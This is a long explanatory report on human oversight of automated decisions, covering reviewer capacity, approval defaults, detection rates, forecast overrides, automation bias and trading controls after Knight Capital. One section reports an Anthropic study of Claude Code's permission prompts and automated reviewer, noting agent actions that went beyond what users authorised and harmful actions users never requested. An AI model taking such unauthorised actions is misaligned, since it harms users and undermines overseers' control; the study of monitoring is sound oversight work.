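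Review windows shorten at the same time, because other companies are competing for the same lorries and carriers are holding their prices for less time. If the window shrinks from 30 minutes to 10, proposals start to miss it about seven minutes after the surge begins. The cases are also unfamiliar, so reviews probably take longer and the agent is more likely to be wrong. A team staffed for an average month is therefore too small when review would be most useful.

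Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a similar problem when the power failed in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Its cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but occasionally ask the company to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and late replies added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reported that cars froze and caused traffic jams. Stopping to ask carried its own risk, because a car waiting in the middle of a junction is a hazard.

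Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, and then announced a software update that would let them cross such junctions "more decisively", as Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported. The company planned to reduce the queue of requests by giving the cars more authority in the unusual conditions where it had wanted a check. That may be justified if the earlier requests rarely changed what a car did. Before a disruption, a company with an automated purchasing agent can examine its approval records to see whether reviews rarely changed the agent's decisions.

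### Supervising several machines at once

A person who monitors agents without approving each proposal also has limited capacity. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at the same time *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Interaction effort (IE) is roughly the time a person spends attending to one robot, and neglect time (NT) is how long the robot then performs acceptably without attention:

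FO = (IE + NT) / IE

If a planner spends two minutes instructing a freight agent that then works acceptably for 18 minutes (invented figures), the fan-out, or number of agents the planner can manage at once, is 20 / 2 = 10. In practice it would be lower, because each interaction takes longer when the planner has to work out which of many agents needs attention and recall what it was doing.

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a version of the formula that replaces the numerator with activity time, the time a robot makes progress after a command. In each competition, eight people raced to find ten targets in simulated mazes, each using 18 robots. On average, people kept 1.5 robots moving when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when they bounced off obstacles, and 5.1 when they planned a way around them. The 5.1 average rose to 9.1 with fewer obstacles and fell to 4.0 with a smaller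 screen.

Speed had the opposite effect. When the robots that stopped at obstacles moved three times as fast, they reached the next obstacle sooner, and fan-out fell from 2.5 to 0.9, meaning a person could no longer keep even one robot moving all the time. A faster purchasing agent likewise reaches its next difficult decision sooner, which can offset the reviewer's attention saved by making the agent more skilled.

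The experiments support the formula only indirectly. Olsen and Wood could not observe how long people spent thinking about each robot, so they calculated interaction effort from the formula and checked whether it stayed roughly constant across robot types. It mostly did, except when fan-out was very low. The robots were also easier to supervise than purchasing agents, because a robot that needs help stops moving, while an agent that orders the wrong motors keeps going.

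Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, studied the time machines lose while they wait for a person. They added waiting time (WT) to the formula, with IT as interaction time:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

In the freight example, one minute of waiting lowers fan-out from 10 to 7 (18 / 3 + 1). Cummings and Mitchell count the time a machine waits because the person is busy with another machine, and the time it waits because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help.

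Twelve people each supervised four simulated military aircraft with time-critical targets. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one, far more than queues did. In the harder session, including waiting time in the estimate lowered the predicted number of aircraft one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped. The smallest drop came with software that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version recommended ways to avoid future busy periods, and people became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked current problems.

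Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. But the finding about unnoticed problems matters for companies that replace sign-off with monitoring. They may eliminate the queue of proposals but still have problems waiting for attention, and they would have no list showing how many.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If Brantholt kept its reviewers within that limit, reviewing every order would take about 90 people instead of 63.

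### Choices when there are too many proposals

Companies should decide in advance what happens when reviewers fall behind. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and each level of risk. When proposals exceed that maximum, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers.

Adding reviewers reduces delays by more than their number suggests, because whoever is free can take the next proposal. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for building legal and company rules into agents' software, gives the standard formula for several reviewers who share a queue. By that formula, a second reviewer at Brantholt would cut the average time per proposal, including the wait, from one hour to about four minutes at 19 proposals an hour. Three reviewers could handle the storm's 48 an hour in an average of about six minutes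 each, but they would be busy only 27% of the time on a normal day. Brantholt could train other staff to help during a disruption, but the storm will probably keep them busy too.

*Batching* means reviewing similar proposals together. A planner who opens a supplier's file once for 20 orders saves the time of switching between cases, and may notice that all 20 quantities are slightly too high. But if proposals arrive at 16 an hour, the first waits over an hour for the batch to fill. That delay is acceptable for an order of bolts if the supplier takes orders until 4 p.m., but too long for a change of carrier. A planner who checks only the batch's total before approving it is also giving something closer to a general authorisation than a sign-off on each order.

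A stricter referral rule sends fewer cases to people but leaves more errors unreviewed. Besanson argues that a company can't set its referral rule separately from its staffing, because the rule determines how many cases arrive. The danger is that staffing then determines which risks the company looks at. The US Department of Justice alleged, and U.S. Bank's parent company accepted, that the bank limited the number of alerts from its transaction-monitoring software according to staffing levels and resources. When the bank had more than $340 billion in assets, it employed only 32 people to investigate possible money laundering. According to the department, some employees knew from internal tests that the bank was failing to report large numbers of suspicious transactions.

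FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, found that the bank had wilfully broken the law. The bank paid the Treasury $70 million and made further payments under the Justice Department's actions. A purchasing department rarely breaks the law by buying too many castings, but it can make the same mistake by raising its approval threshold until no cases are waiting for review. It should at least record which cases the new threshold excludes from review and what losses it expects from them.

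*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for managing review in fields where errors have serious consequences, makes the shortage of review time visible by having an institution cap its reviewers' total hours, for example at 100 a week. Submissions above the cap take a separate path, such as identity verification. That path also has limited capacity, so a second queue forms if too many cases use it. If the institution admits cases by their estimated review time and must finish all of them within the week, it also needs to leave spare hours for reviews that take longer than estimated.

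*Ranking by stakes* lets reviewers prevent the largest losses first, but they also have to consider deadlines. Suppose reviewing a contract takes 15 minutes, avoids an expected loss of €300 and can wait two hours, while reviewing a change of carrier takes three minutes, avoids an expected loss of €120 and must be finished within ten minutes (invented figures). A planner can meet both deadlines only by reviewing the carrier change first. Ranking also doesn't increase the number of proposals a person can review. During the storm, Brantholt's reviewer could pick the 20 most important proposals each hour, but the other 28 would go unread.

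*Slowing the agent*, for instance with a rate limit, gives reviewers time to catch up. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot can go longer without attention but also takes longer to reach its target. Delaying an order for bolts that the plant needs next month does almost no harm. But slowing the agent doesn't help with late shipments, which then wait for the agent instead of the reviewer while carriers' offers expire.

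### When time runs out

Some proposals will still go unanswered before their window closes, and the company must decide whether to approve or reject these by default. During the storm, this default would apply to 28 of every 48 proposals at Brantholt (58%), so whoever chose it would have more influence over that day's freight than the reviewer.

Besanson requires the system to refuse a proposal if no approver responds in time, and refusal is also IMDA's default when approvers are unreachable. In his procurement example, an order of €50,000 or more is refused if no manager responds within ten minutes. He argues that approval by default would cancel the rule referring these orders to a manager when the queue is overloaded. Anyone who could flood the queue could also get proposals approved unread.

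But refusal could block many sound orders. If the managers were as busy as Brantholt's reviewer on a normal day, who gets 16 proposals an hour and spends three minutes on each, about half of the decisions would take longer than ten minutes. Even if expired proposals left the queue at once, more than a quarter would miss the deadline.

Approval by default, as in the aircraft experiment's 30-second veto, keeps goods moving but replaces sign-off with monitoring and the power to intervene. A decision may take effect without the person having looked at it. The EDPS holds that people can handle unforeseen situations only if they have enough time to react.

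The sign-off test can help reviewers choose between the two defaults. The expected loss from approving an unread proposal is p·L, where p is the chance of a serious error and L is the loss it would cause. The expected loss from refusing the proposal is (1 − p)·G, where G is again the value of a good proposal. In the invented examples below, the two defaults suit different decisions.

| Proposal | p | L | G | Approve unread | Refuse unread |
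|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change of carrier | 5% | €4,000 | €900 | €200 | €855 |
| Supplier's new bank account | 2% | €60,000 | €50 | €1,200 | €49 |

Approving the change of carrier is cheaper than refusing it as long as p stays below about 18%. If the storm raised p to 20%, approval would cost €800 and refusal €720. A default that works on ordinary days may therefore be wrong in a disruption, and a company that approves by default also needs a limit on how much it can commit that way.

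Sometimes a cheap temporary action is better than either answer. Brantholt's agent could keep the original booking and pay a small refundable deposit to hold a place with the second carrier, giving the reviewer another hour to decide.

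## Whether human reviewers catch bad decisions

A reviewer can read a bad proposal in time and still approve it. The detection rates in the sign-off examples so far were invented. The AI company Anthropic has measured a detection rate in a large experiment, though in software development rather than purchasing.

### Anthropic's planted commands

Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user's permission by default before running a command, because some commands delete files or send data to outsiders. Anthropic then made an automated reviewer the default for most individual and team subscribers, and defended the change with an experiment described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

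A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the command shown in one routine permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approval did no damage.

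The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that it let through, or about 5%, and the other 110 got past both. Adding the testers to the automated reviewer would therefore have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but a company that puts a person behind an automated reviewer can't assume that the person will catch what the software misses.

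Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands as the sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of those that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomized the planted command's position, so the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may also have been the less careful ones.

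In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts and 39% of the plans it presents before starting a larger task. The difference suggests that people engage more with plans, which come up less often and describe the work in terms they care about. It doesn't show that they catch more errors, because people also reject plans for other reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of 100 plans contain a serious error. A user could reject 39 plans because she wanted the work done differently and still approve all five that contain errors. A test with planted errors would be needed to measure how many people catch.

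The experiment has other limits. Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands they refused, so readers can't tell how selective they were. A comparison of real sessions had a similar result. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. But users had chosen which type of review to use, and a model graded the harm.

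The automated reviewer's 89% may not hold elsewhere either. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier account from Anthropic, reports that the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic called the tool arguably a step backwards for anyone who checks every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

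Purchasing differs from coding in ways that could push the detection rate up or down. A programmer can recognize a dangerous command by reading it, but a reviewer has to check the stock to see that an order for 5,000 seals should have been for 500. Wexmoor's planners do know their parts, though, and they have to deal with the consequences of their mistakes. The 13.6% rate therefore can't be applied directly to purchase orders, but rates this low are clearly possible and would change some of the earlier results. The invented supplier contract needed a detection rate of 18% to justify sign-off, so reviewers who did no better than Anthropic's testers would cost Wexmoor more than they saved.

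### When people override supply-chain software

Field studies in supply chains compare results with and without people's changes to a program's recommendations. This measures more than whether reviewers catch bad recommendations, because people also change good ones. In the sign-off test, losses from those unnecessary changes count as losses from rejecting good proposals.

Some of the best evidence comes from car parts, where deciding what to stock is hard. One retailer supplies nearly half a million parts, but an average store has room for about 25,000, according to FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) reports an experiment at a car-parts retailer that used software to recommend removing products from particular stores. The retailer's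 merchants, who manage the product ranges, could overrule the software. For each of 4,397 products, the company followed the software's recommendation in a randomly chosen 15% or so of the stores concerned and the merchants' decisions in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

Merchants' overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing and lowered them on mature and declining ones. A new part has a short sales history, so a merchant who talks to suppliers and garages may know something that is not yet in the data. For an older part, years of sales data already reflect most of what the merchant knows. In its account of the study, George Mason University (2021) suggests that merchants could choose which products to carry while software distributes the stock among stores.

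Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, tested a related arrangement at a spare-parts chain. Merchants could change the demand forecast that went into the inventory software, but the software made the final decision. In an experiment with 17,476 products and 24 merchants, the adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% on average compared with full automation.

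The two experiments involved different sets of products, so they don't prove that changing a forecast is always better than changing a decision. Changing the forecast may still be better, because a merchant who expects a competitor to close can raise the forecast and let the software work out how much stock each store needs. If she changes the stock directly, she has to work that out herself.

The 20% of products with the highest total margin produced 97% of the gain from merchants' adjustments, and adjustments lost money in some low-margin groups. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of established low-margin products, nearly the same share as for established high-margin ones (82%). They could have left much of the range alone and spent the time on products where their knowledge produced a gain.

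Kesavan and colleagues also set out when an adjustment improves a forecast. Let ε be the software's error and η the person's change. The variance of the error after the change is

Var(ε + η) = Var(ε) + Var(η) + 2 Cov(ε, η)

Every set of changes adds its own variance, Var(η). The changes reduce the total variance only if they offset the software's errors enough that Cov(ε, η) is below −½ Var(η). In the experiment, the merchants' changes added about 2,360 to the variance and removed about 4,130, for a net reduction of about 1,770.

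A planner who usually adjusts forecasts in the right direction can still make them less accurate overall. Suppose the software's forecast for a pump is always wrong by 100 units, too high in half the months and too low in the others, and a planner moves each forecast by 60 units. The error falls to 40 when she picks the right direction and rises to 160 when she picks the wrong one. She must be right more than 65% of the time to reduce the average squared error, so if she is right 60% of the time, she increases it.

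Planners often adjust forecasts in the wrong direction. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies and sat in on the meetings where managers approved changes. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their software's forecasts, and one of them, a food manufacturer, adjusted 91%. At the three non-retail companies, adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. But more than a third of the upward adjustments should have been downward. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the error would have fallen by more than 20 points.

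Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encourage. Larger adjustments did better than small ones, probably because managers need a good reason to risk a large change. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), a fuller analysis of the same companies, found that small adjustments often damaged accuracy.

The retailer's upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%, but its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is meant to be higher than likely sales. The company had never defined which of these it meant by a forecast. Before judging reviewers by their results, an evaluator has to check that they were trying to estimate the number being measured.

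Newer evidence is also discouraging. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, combined about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Forecasters' adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of the products. There was little sign that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond to irrelevant cues instead. This weakens the common argument for sign-off that people know things the agent does not. They may well have such knowledge, but the company has to make sure they use it.

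Sometimes an override exposes a fault in the software's goal. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar et al., 2010) studied 19,417 product-store combinations across five supermarkets. Store managers regularly moved recommended orders from busy days to quieter ones. They took account of the cost of unpacking and shelving goods and the extra sales from fuller shelves, both of which the system left out. The researchers then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with a similar amount of stock.

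Changing the timing of orders isn't always so sensible. In the field experiment in *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers delayed orders that the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended nothing, which the paper links to bias. The two groups of managers might look alike in the order records alone, so a company needs to ask why managers made a change before deciding whether to forbid it or build it into the software.

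In warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, an algorithm told workers which box to use and how to pack it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that packing took longer as a result. In some cases the workers had better information than the algorithm, and in others they were avoiding a complicated instruction. The researchers wrote a new algorithm that predicted and allowed for such departures, then randomly assigned orders to the old or the new one. For the packages the new algorithm targeted, workers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time instead of 29.5%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

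Together, the studies support human changes when the sales history is short, a lot of money depends on the forecast, or the software leaves out a real cost. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, similarly reports gains when past data are limited or conditions uncertain, and losses when managers respond to pressure from colleagues or badly designed incentives. Results also vary with the setting. Drawing on their work with vending machines, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* that full override rights can lower performance. But in a classroom inventory experiment, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that people working with AI recommendations earned more on average than either people or AI agents alone.

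This is a reason for Wexmoor to consult planners about a new pump, an important customer or a change in the market instead of having them review every replenishment order for familiar bolts. It is also a reason to ask planners for the fact the agent lacks instead of a general opinion on its proposal.

### Why reviewers approve bad proposals

Automation bias affects experts too. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors around 55% of the time when they could have checked the automated system against other information in front of them.

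A good explanation from the system may not help reviewers catch a bad decision. In another experiment that the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, some with recommendations from a machine-learning system. They made worse choices when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. An agent built on a language model can write a fluent case for almost any warehouse site, so a well-written argument is poor evidence that the site is good.

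Managers can also react too strongly to poor AI forecasts. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer. Managers adjusted poor forecasts more when the forecasts came from an AI system than when they came from a traditional one. A planner might therefore approve an agent's orders out of habit for months, then distrust sound orders after one conspicuous mistake.

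Approving decisions out of habit is somewhat reasonable when errors are rare. If 1% of orders are seriously wrong, a planner who approves every order unread is right 99 times in 100. A purchasing manager who approves one supplier contract a month, each with a 5% chance of serious error, would see such an error about once every 20 months, so she gets very little practice at recognising one.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the EDPS quotes at length, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor of an automatic system "has been given an impossible task". A company installs the system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The operator can't verify in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

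Wexmoor's ordering agent might combine sales, delivery times and stock for 9,000 parts, and no planner could repeat that work in six minutes. A planner can check whether an order looks plausible, which would catch a quantity ten times too large but not a fault that adds 4% to every order.

Bainbridge also pointed out that operators lose skills they don't use, yet need them most when the automatic system fails. *The oversight paradox* applies this to AI. People learn to judge a task by doing it, so a better agent that does the task for them can leave them less able to notice its errors. The article compares this to a lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts instead of writing any. It doesn't measure how fast people lose these skills, and those who review work closely may keep more of them than those who only click to approve.

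The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, just as pilots must sometimes fly without autopilot. Wexmoor could have each planner set the orders for 50 parts once a month before seeing the agent's drafts. That would take a few hours, and the company could then compare the two sets of orders to see where planners and the agent disagree.

Even a skilled and alert approver may decide in name only. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority belongs to whoever has the relevant information.

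In their model, a manager can choose among several projects, some of which would be very bad for her. She spends effort to learn which is best and succeeds with probability E. Her subordinate does the same and succeeds with probability e. If the manager is informed, she chooses for herself. If only the subordinate is informed, she accepts his recommendation, because their interests are similar enough that it beats choosing blindly. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

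(1 − E) × e

An agent nearly always has a proposal, so e is close to 1. If a planner has time to properly review 20% of its proposals, the agent in effect decides the other 80%, even if company rules require her approval for all of them. Approving the rest is usually better than refusing proposals that are probably sound when she knows of nothing better. But apart from lucky refusals, her detection rate cannot exceed 20%.

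Aghion and Tirole found that an overloaded manager gives subordinates more real authority, which can help because it encourages them to look for good projects. Those subordinates are people with careers and preferences, and a software agent doesn't obviously need such encouragement. The more useful lesson for a company using agents is that giving a manager more decisions to approve can reduce her control, because she learns less about each one.

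Approvers may also know that a proposal is bad and still hesitate to refuse it. The EDPS cites Polish employment offices, which from 2014 to 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into groups that received different support. Advisers could override its classifications, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to people receiving welfare, staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but management set targets that rewarded volume, and many staff processed them without proper review.

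### Ben Green's critique and the replies

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, used this kind of evidence to assess 41 policies that require people to oversee software used in government decisions. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argued that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. He also argued that the requirement makes faulty software seem acceptable and lets the agencies and vendors responsible for the software shift the blame to the person overseeing it.

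Green proposed putting the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review and approve that justification.

A study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (Gaudeul et al., 2025), summarised by the EDPS, supports part of his criticism. In its experiments, 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that design, and some received none. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Human reviewers can therefore approve a harmful recommendation even when they understand it.

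One answer to Green is that oversight fails when organisations set it up badly. Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose conditions the EDPS adopts, hold that an overseer needs a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to overrule the system and intentions that fit the role. In many of the failures above, the overseers lacked at least one of these. The Polish advisers had too little freedom, and the Robodebt staff had targets that worked against careful review. But the four conditions, though necessary, are not sufficient. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command and could read the dangerous one, and most still approved it.

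In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof and colleagues (2023) agree that combining people and machines can produce the worst of both, with the person slowing the machine down and the machine's speed preventing careful judgement. But they argue that lawmakers should decide what the person is there to do and design the whole system around that. The person may be there to catch errors, to slow a process down, or to treat someone affected by the decision with respect. A low detection rate is then a weaker objection to human review, though still a serious one for a company that requires sign-off to prevent losses.

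The disagreement is largely about how much human review can improve under better conditions. The car-parts experiments give some reason for optimism, since merchants who could change forecasts added value, but they don't show that the same people would catch rare, serious errors. Green's proposal is useful even for a private company that owes the public no vote on its software. Anyone who wants to count sign-off as a safeguard should have to show evidence of what share of bad decisions it catches.

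### Presenting a strategic proposal

Strategic decisions offer the best chance of good conditions for human review, because they are rare and can usually wait. Suppose an agent recommends that Wexmoor open a distribution centre (all figures here are invented and ignore discounting). The centre would cost €1.4 million a year for ten years and save €9 in freight on each pump that passes through it. The agent forecasts 200,000 pumps a year, which would save €1.8 million and leave a net gain of €400,000 a year.

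Before the logistics manager sees this recommendation, she should write down her own estimates of the volume and the saving, and which option she would choose. If she reads "200,000" first, she will probably settle on a number close to it. She also has to use different evidence, such as conversations with large wholesalers, because an estimate based on the agent's sales forecast would repeat its errors. Suppose she arrives at 175,000 pumps.

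Her number isn't necessarily better than the agent's, since the forecasting studies give little reason to trust an unsupported human estimate, particularly an optimistic one from someone who wants the project. But the company can now investigate the gap of 25,000 pumps, which would have stayed hidden if it had only asked her to approve the agent's figure.

The request should then compare real *alternatives*, including doing nothing and waiting. An agent that offers one site and two obviously worse ones has already made most of the decision. At Wexmoor, the manager asks about hiring space from a logistics firm, which would charge €7.50 a pump without a long commitment and so leave a gain of €1.50 a pump. The yearly gains would be:

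| Pumps a year | Own centre | Hired space |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (agent's forecast) | €400,000 | €300,000 |
| 175,000 (manager's estimate) | €175,000 | €262,500 |
| 150,000 | −€50,000 | €225,000 |

The choice depends on whose volume figure is right, so someone should list the *key assumptions*, with the source of each and a person who can confirm it. Here, these include the volume, the freight saving and the logistics firm's price. The list should also cover anything the agent could not know, such as a wholesaler's private plan to move its depot.

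*Sensitivity* means how far an assumption can change before the recommendation does. Compared with doing nothing, the centre breaks even at about 156,000 pumps, 22% below the agent's forecast. Compared with hired space, it breaks even at about 187,000, less than 7% below the forecast. If the request had left out hired space, the proposal would have looked much safer than it is.

Several assumptions can also be wrong at the same time. If the volume and the freight saving per pump were both 12% lower than expected, the centre would save €1.394 million, slightly less than its €1.4 million cost. Either error alone would still leave a gain of €184,000. A table that varies one number at a time would not show this loss, and a recession might well lower both demand and freight rates.

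If a director disagrees with an assumption, it is better to change that number and rerun the calculation than to negotiate over the final answer. This follows the arrangement that worked for the spare-parts merchants and records what the director believed. Fildes and Goodwin recommend recording an explicit reason for every adjustment. In their survey, 69% of companies claimed to keep such records, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

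The reviewer should also see the choice, the figures and the evidence against the proposal before she reads the agent's argument for it. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from its automated reviewer entirely, in case they persuade it to make a bad decision. A director, though, will probably need the explanation to understand a complex proposal.

*Enough time* means time to check the assumptions as well as time in the meeting. Wexmoor might allow three weeks, with the right to extend if an important figure is still unconfirmed. The proposal should also come early on the agenda. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in forecast meetings examined the first items and approved the later ones with little scrutiny. This is only an anecdote, but it resembles what happened to Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts.

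Finally, the manager must be able to refuse without penalty. If she rejects the centre and demand then reaches 200,000, everyone can see the savings Wexmoor missed, but if demand falls, nobody sees the losses she prevented. This gives her a personal reason to approve even when refusing is the better decision. The company can reduce that pressure by judging her on the evidence and reasons she recorded at the time, setting no approval targets, and letting her answer "not yet" without proving the agent wrong.

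## Controlling decisions made faster than people can review them

Many operational decisions take effect before anyone could read them, whereas a board can spend three weeks considering a distribution centre. Stockbrokers had this problem before purchasing departments did. Their software sends orders far too fast for a person to approve each one, and regulators in the US and the EU have written detailed rules on the controls required instead.

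### Knight Capital

In 2012 the broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August its order software malfunctioned for 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces the failure to a software update a few days earlier.

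Knight's router, called SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on code that counted completed shares to stop it once an order was full. Knight moved that code in 2005 and didn't retest Power Peg. For a new service starting on 1 August 2012, Knight wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. Knight installed the new code over several days, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

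When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it received no signal that the original orders were complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

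Knight had a chance to prevent this. Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, senior employees at Knight noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. If Knight's unwanted positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit almost immediately. Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Its monitoring screen showed positions without the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy, and generated no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure.

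The router kept trading while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC found that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### Rules for automated trading

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of failure in November 2010. The market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that reject orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an abnormal price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The controls must act before an order reaches the market, so a report sent after a trade cannot meet these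 requirements.

The rule also makes the broker responsible for the financial controls, which must be under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot loosen the limits on its own trading. The broker must review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying, and he did not notice the difference. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

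The EU's equivalent, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), is more specific. Firms that trade by algorithm must cap the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. They must count every order towards these limits as soon as they send it, whereas Knight's position limits ignored outstanding orders. Firms must also have a *kill function*, which cancels all their unexecuted orders at once. According to ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, a single decision should be enough to withdraw all orders or any subset of them.

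The law firm Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* notes that neither the regulation nor the directive behind it mentions AI. A non-binding briefing from ESMA (2026) does cover it, and firms should consider in their yearly self-assessment how AI influences their trading algorithms.

Exchanges have their own controls. A *trading halt* pauses trading when prices move too far too fast, which gives people time to find out why. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have ways to manage volatility and a policy on cancelling orders and trades. The text published by Better Regulation also requires them to limit how many orders each member sends per second, and lets them suspend a member's access. But a halt depends on price moves, and a firm can lose a great deal without moving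 prices much. In about half of the stocks Knight traded by mistake, its orders made up over 20% of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%, so price limits alone might have missed the mistaken trades in the other stocks.

### Price swings too brief for people

Some price swings end before a person could react. In 2013, Neil Johnson and colleagues reported 18,520 such events in US shares between 2006 and 2011, according to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*. The usual definition is a price move of at least 0.8% in one direction within 1.5 seconds, over at least ten trades. Johnson and colleagues proposed that markets enter an "all-machine phase" at this speed, in which algorithms react to one another and people cannot intervene.

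In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) disputed that explanation. They found 5,529 events in large US companies' shares in 2007 and 2008. In about 60% of them, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5%, and a person could have sent such an order. Their data recorded times only to the nearest second, so they could not follow the sequence in detail.

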